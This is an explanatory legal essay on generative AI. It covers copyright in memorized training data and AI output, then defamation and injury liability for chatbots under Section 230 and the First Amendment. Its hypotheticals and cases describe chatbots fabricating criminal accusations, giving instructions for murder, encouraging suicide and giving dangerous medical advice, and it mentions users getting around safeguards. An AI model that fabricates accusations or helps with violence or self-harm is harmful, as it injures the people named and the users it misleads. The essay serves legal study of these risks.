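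No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorized. Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. A Munich court held that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its output, and the ruling is under appeal. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. Both could be right under Lemley and Cooper's test, because a text model may reproduce a lyric easily while an image model retains very little of any one photograph.

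Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object that extraction does not prove there is a copy in the model. Researchers who extract text supply a prompt from the book and already know what they are looking for, so part of the information comes from them. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain, which carries information about what the person saw but doesn't show that the brain contains a copy of the picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate program fills in the picture from the scan, whereas a language model produces the text itself, and that properly designed tests rule out the prompt as the source.

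The reply is convincing for Harry Potter, since a few words of prompt can't supply 304 pages. The objection is stronger for books that a model reproduces only in fragments. Cooper and colleagues admit that nobody would pirate a book 50 tokens at a time, because anyone doing so would need at least half of the book to write the prompts.

Lemley and Cooper want much the same rule as Haviv and colleagues, one that would judge a model by its output. Haviv and colleagues think copyright law already separates memorization from copying. Lemley and Cooper doubt it, at least in the United States, where courts have not required a copy to communicate anything to anyone. Ideally they would delete the word "reproduced" from the statutory definition of a copy, so that only copies that reach people would count. But they are wary of asking Congress, because industry lobbyists might make the law worse. Judges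 could reach a similar result by treating a model's weights like the temporary copies that streaming services make, but most of those last for seconds, and weights can last for years.

### The output: who owns the new story?

Most output does not closely resemble any particular book. In *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, Lemley (2024) argues that this output will change copyright more than the fights over training will. Suppose someone asks a model for a story about a school for wizards, told by the school's cook. The request is only an idea, which copyright does not protect. The AI supplies the story's expression, but American law recognises only human authors. The person's creativity went into the prompt. Copyright has rewarded the answers to such questions for centuries, and would have to start rewarding people for asking good ones.

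The Copyright Office accepts in theory that a user can contribute enough creativity to be an author, but it has refused registration even to people who put a lot of work into their prompts. British law protects computer-generated works and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. OpenAI's terms give users whatever rights the company has in the output, "if any". Lemley expects more pressure to find an owner as AI-generated works become valuable, but he thinks any American protection would be thin.

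Proving infringement would also become harder. A copyright owner normally has to show substantial similarity, meaning the defendant's work takes enough of the protected expression. Close similarity is also good evidence of copying, because two people rarely write the same page independently. But with AI, two people can get identical output from different prompts. Lemley therefore wants courts to ask whether the defendant saw and copied the prompt, according to The Regulatory Review's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025). That would be hard to prove, since most people never publish their prompts.

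A rival may not need the prompt, because anyone can copy the finished work if nobody owns it. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Traditional Copyright Law*, an episode of the podcast AI lab TL;DR, Lemley said that game companies that save money by using AI might be shocked when others freely copy their backgrounds.

He takes this further in *The End of Software Copyright* (2026). Surveys suggest that nearly 90 percent of programmers use AI tools, and Lemley argues that the resulting code is uncopyrightable however the tool produces it:

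- If the tool reproduces someone else's proprietary code, the user loses protection even for original code that is mixed in with it.
- If the tool reproduces open-source code, most open-source licences require the user to let others copy the new program as well, even if the user had no idea the code was there.
- If the tool generates new code, there is no human author and so no copyright.

The argument about new code matters most, because the others apply only when a tool reproduces existing code. It is strongest for programs that AI writes almost entirely. Many programs still mix human and AI-generated code, and the human parts can keep their protection. The open-source argument also doesn't fully support Lemley's conclusion. Open-source licences are enforced through copyright, so a programmer bound by one loses exclusive control of the program, but the program can still be copyrighted.

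The copyright scholar Edward Lee thinks the law should protect more of this work. In *Vibe Coding Authorship*, he criticises the Copyright Office for refusing protection to anything a person creates with "prompts alone". That includes programs made by "vibe coding", in which a person describes what they want and an AI writes the code. Lee has argued elsewhere that people should get copyright in AI-prompted works that show at least a minimally creative selection or arrangement. A programmer who chose and arranged the parts of a program might meet that standard.

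But Lee agrees with Lemley about where things are heading. In *Will Anthropic's Boris Cherny Be the One Most Responsible for Killing Copyrights* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), he describes how Cherny has set up loops in which Claude determines what code to write next. Someone who works that way makes few choices that a court could treat as authorship. Lee suggests that Congress create a separate form of protection for AI-generated programs, lasting three years if the owner registers the program and one year otherwise.

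Lemley does not expect the software industry to collapse, and he thinks even proprietary software will probably survive. A company that runs its program on its own servers can keep the code secret and needs copyright mainly if the code leaks.

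## A chatbot that says something harmful: Section 230, the First Amendment and liability

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot what crimes a job applicant, Brian Lee, has committed. The chatbot answers that Lee committed a robbery on March 25, 2023, and quotes a newspaper report. Lee has never robbed anyone, and the report doesn't exist.

Lee and his robbery come from *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), which Lemley wrote with Peter Henderson and Tatsunori Hashimoto, a Stanford computer scientist. At the time, ChatGPT 3.5 generated a false statement that Lemley had been liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he has written articles about them. When a user asks about someone's crimes, a chatbot's most likely answer names a crime, even if the person didn't commit one.

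Section 230 could end Lee's suit at the start. If it doesn't, he has to prove that the company was at fault to win damages, and the First Amendment makes that harder.

### Who supplied the accusation?

A judge could dismiss Lee's suit under Section 230 only if three conditions were met. First, the company must run an interactive computer service. An online chatbot almost certainly qualifies, though a model running offline on a user's own computer may not. Second, Lee's claim must treat the company as a publisher or speaker, as a defamation claim does but some claims about defective products do not. Third, the information must come from someone other than the company, which is the difficult condition to meet for generative AI.

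If the chatbot had quoted a real newspaper report that wrongly accused Lee, the newspaper would have provided the information. Lee could sue the newspaper, but Section 230 would probably protect the AI company. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 protected Google when its search results displayed an allegedly defamatory snippet from another website. In Lee's case no report exists and the software composed the accusation, so Henderson and colleagues think Section 230 is unlikely to apply.

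Many systems do some quoting and some composing, and their design affects the answer:

- A system that only quotes has the best claim to immunity, but it can still lose it by changing what a quotation means. Google once answered a search about what to do during a seizure with a website's list of things not to do. A system that joined Lee's name to a sentence about another man's robbery would have created the false accusation itself.
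- A retrieval-augmented system searches the web and writes an answer from the results. An accurate paraphrase resembles a search snippet, but these systems can also add claims that appear in none of their sources.
- A plain language model mostly composes new text. Its developer would have a better argument if the model reproduced a memorized article or repeated an accusation from the user's prompt.
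- Human feedback complicates all of this. If a company hires people to write model answers, the output looks more like the company's own speech. Ratings that users give without the company's direction look more like information from outsiders.

Henderson and colleagues worry that these distinctions reward the wrong designs. A company whose system copies a website's encouragement of suicide word for word might keep its immunity, while a company that trains its model to avoid such text might lose it. Congress wrote Section 230 partly because earlier law had penalised services for moderating content, and this outcome would bring that penalty back. Copyright law gives companies the opposite incentive, because a system that stays close to its sources has a weaker fair use defence.

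A lesser-known part of Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Henderson and colleagues would read it to mean that an effort to reduce false output should never increase a company's liability. They reject categorical immunity for generative AI because models write new text. They also oppose a rule that Section 230 never covers generative AI, because such a rule might make some models impossible to release and could affect older services that depend on the statute.

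Jess Miers, a legal scholar, has argued since 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT and similar tools because their output derives from other people's information (the training data and the prompt), much as search results do. Another argument for immunity is practical: it lets a company end a weak lawsuit before the costs mount. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made that protection less valuable by holding that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns of long and expensive suits. The case was about Meta's social media business, but the same delay would hurt an AI developer, especially a small one.

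The argument from derivation would also protect people who defame others. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, published a reply that borrows a point from the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh: people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and nobody thinks this excuses them from defamation. If the accusation against Lee did not exist before the chatbot produced it, no one else can have provided it.

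Miers has a better argument about users who trick a model. She told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got around them. But a court can rule for the company in that case by finding that it was not at fault, without giving it immunity.

The few relevant American rulings mostly fit the distinction between handling other people's content and creating new content. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a federal court in Northern California held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a platform doesn't lose Section 230 protection by moderating posts with generative AI. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the same court found that the statute might not cover advertisements that Meta's AI tools had enhanced or revised. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, think platforms could become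 liable for the advertisements their tools produce if other courts follow *Bouck*. All three decisions come from trial judges, and none concerns a chatbot's answer.

A German case comes much closer to Lee's. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had confused two Munich publishers with other companies and falsely associated them with scams. These connections appeared in none of the linked sources. A Munich court treated the summary as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction against the false claims, as Techdirt reported in July 2026. The court made the same distinction that Henderson and colleagues make for retrieval-augmented systems, although Section 230 does not apply in Germany.

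### What Lee has to prove

Defamation requires a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. The defendant must also have been at fault and have communicated the statement to at least one person other than the person it concerns. The answer to the employer meets the communication requirement, but Lee would have no claim if he had looked himself up and nobody else had seen the result.

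The prompt partly determines whether the output is a statement of fact. If a user asks for a story about a robber named Brian Lee, the user knows the result is fiction. Anyone who then passes the story off as news is responsible for that. Henderson and colleagues are less sure about a user who asks for facts to support the argument that Lee committed the robbery, since that user might want a story or believe the accusation.

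Fault is the biggest obstacle. A private citizen like Lee must show at least negligence, meaning that the defendant knew or should have known the statement was false. A politician or a celebrity must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model has no intent, so a court has to look at the people behind it, who had probably never heard of Lee.

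Every AI company knows that its chatbot sometimes makes false claims about people, and Lee would have a good case if that general knowledge were enough. But in copyright suits against video sites, courts required knowledge of particular infringements, and Henderson and colleagues think courts may require similarly specific knowledge here, at least for public figures. Lee would be in a stronger position if he had reported the error and the company had let the chatbot keep repeating it. If the employer had no reason to doubt the accusation, he might not be liable for passing it on either, which could leave Lee with nobody to sue.

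This rule could also discourage companies from investigating their models' mistakes, since an investigation produces evidence of what they knew. Too much liability might lead a developer to train its chatbot to say only good things about people, or to refuse all questions about them. Users would then lose true information about a politician's crimes or a sexual predator's record.

Henderson and colleagues would drop the state-of-mind test in AI defamation cases and make a company liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false output. Those practices might include correcting a persistent error after a complaint, with safeguards against people who complain to suppress the truth.

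*Walters v. OpenAI* tested several of these points. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was involved in an embezzlement scheme. On May 19, 2025, a Georgia trial court gave OpenAI summary judgment. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce errors showed the company had been neither negligent nor malicious.

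Henderson and colleagues correctly expected fault to protect AI companies. They were less accurate about warnings, which they thought would usually fail to protect them because many users ignore warnings and because OpenAI advertised "Instant Answers". They allowed an exception for a warning that stops the user from believing the output. The facts in *Walters* were close to that, since the journalist soon worked out that the claim was false and never published it. Lee would have better evidence if the employer had rejected him because of the answer.

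The court also counted OpenAI's safety work in its favour, which is the opposite of what Henderson and colleagues feared. If other courts do the same, companies will have a good legal reason to keep improving their models. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't address Section 230 because OpenAI chose not to rely on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company saw no point in risking a bad precedent when it could win on ordinary defamation law.

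### When someone gets killed

Suppose a user who believes the accusation asks the chatbot how to kill Lee without getting caught, then follows its instructions. The First Amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime, so Lee's family could try to sue the AI company for aiding the murder.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after someone used the book to kill three people. But the publisher had formally conceded that it intended to help murderers, which few defendants will do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowing ISIS used their sites did not make social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack in Istanbul.

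A company that trains its chatbot to be helpful does not intend to help Lee's killer. Knowing that some users ask for dangerous advice is probably not enough to make it liable. Henderson and colleagues therefore expect liability only in extreme cases. A more plausible defendant would be someone who deliberately retrained a model to assist with crimes.

A third kind of case, wrongful death, could arise if Lee confided in the chatbot about the accusation and it encouraged him to kill himself. His family would have to prove fault and that the output caused his death. In one Massachusetts case, a court convicted a woman of involuntary manslaughter, which required only recklessness, for pressuring her boyfriend to kill himself. It is harder to call a company reckless about a conversation that none of its employees saw. The company could also blame Lee's mental health, as defendants in such cases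 often do.

Bad advice raises similar problems. Courts have held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for depicting a deadly species as edible, though other courts have allowed some claims over negligent misstatements that led to injury. OpenAI may cite the mushroom case against a Florida pastor who has sued it in California. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

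Some plaintiffs now try to avoid these difficulties by suing over the chatbot's design. A product can be legally defective whatever its maker intended, and Section 230 does not bar every product claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI's companion chatbots after her teenage son killed himself. She argued that the chatbot he had been talking to for months was a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

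Henderson and colleagues had mentioned defective design as a possible basis for liability but barely explored it, noting that courts had not applied product liability to pure speech. Conway's distinction could help Lee's family if the chatbot had no safeguard for users who talk about suicide. It would help less with Lee's own defamation claim, because the words themselves did the harm.

### Does the First Amendment protect the output?

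The fault rules in defamation law come from the First Amendment. If the amendment did not protect AI output, a state could make the company pay Lee even if the company was not at fault.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, think that the First Amendment probably protects AI output. They rely on the rights of three groups of people and don't claim that an AI program itself has rights.

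One argument for First Amendment protection is that a model's makers choose its training data and use human feedback to shape its answers, somewhat as a publisher sets up a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. Volokh and colleagues have doubts about this argument. Companies make many decisions that affect what they publish, including whom to hire, and the First Amendment can't protect every one of those decisions. It's also possible that nobody at the company foresaw a particular answer.

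They put more weight on the rights of listeners. The Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the people who receive them. Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no constitutional rights himself. Similarly, a state that banned AI output critical of the government would deprive voters of arguments they might find persuasive.

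Users also speak with the help of AI, for example when they edit a draft it wrote. Courts protect the right to film police in public because the recording can become part of what the person filming later communicates. Volokh and colleagues think the same reasoning covers using a chatbot.

None of this makes the accusation against Lee lawful. The First Amendment protects newspapers, and they still have to pay for libel. Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that defamation and the other established exceptions also apply to AI. First Amendment protection does mean that Lee has to prove negligence.

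Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees that the output is protected speech. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), he argues that it does not communicate the thoughts of anyone who has First Amendment rights. The makers of a general-purpose model want it to be able to produce almost any message, including many they would reject. Users ask questions because they want something they haven't already thought of. A company's speech rights come from the people in it, so it can't claim a right that none of them has.

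Salib accepts that listeners have an interest in the output, but thinks the Constitution protects that interest only weakly. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist who was due to speak at Stanford. The Supreme Court recognised that American academics wanted to hear him, but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. If AI output is like the speech of a foreigner abroad, a legitimate reason would also be enough to restrict it, and the fault rules in defamation would no longer apply. Where people use AI as a tool for their own speech, Salib would apply a somewhat stricter test, though not the strictest.

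Salib's argument is persuasive about the makers, and Volokh and colleagues concede much of it, but it is weaker about listeners. The visa decision kept a man out of the country but still let Americans read his books, whereas a ban on AI output suppresses the words themselves. Salib also has to deal with *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. He reads it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, but the Court relied on "the addressee's First Amendment rights", which supports Volokh and colleagues.

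*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a different objection to the argument from listeners, which is that the crash of a falling tree does not become speech just because someone hears it. The comparison doesn't work very well, because developers train chatbots to produce text that people can understand and use.

Both views have drawbacks. Salib is mainly concerned with safety laws. If AI output had full First Amendment protection, a ban on instructions for making nerve agents might survive, but a ban broadened to include tear gas, to leave a margin for error, might not. But he admits that his reading of the visa case might let the government suppress particular viewpoints, although he doubts that courts would go that far.

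The First Amendment also creates a problem for Lemley's own proposal to drop the state-of-mind requirement. A test of whether the company used standard practices is close to negligence, which the Constitution already allows in suits by private citizens like Lee. But a senator must prove actual malice, and the test would replace that with a much easier standard. Henderson and colleagues reply that the constitutional limits fit AI poorly because a model has no state of mind. That reply is not enough if the limits protect listeners, as Lemley argues in his article with Volokh. Fear of lawsuits could still lead companies to block true statements about senators, and voters would lose that information.

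In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, the argument that Volokh and colleagues consider strongest. Their prediction that AI output would probably be protected remains unconfirmed. Garcia agreed to settle with the company and Google, another defendant, in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered whether AI output is speech. Scholars were still divided on that question in April, according to the introduction to an article by Evelyn Mary Aswad in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* (2026).
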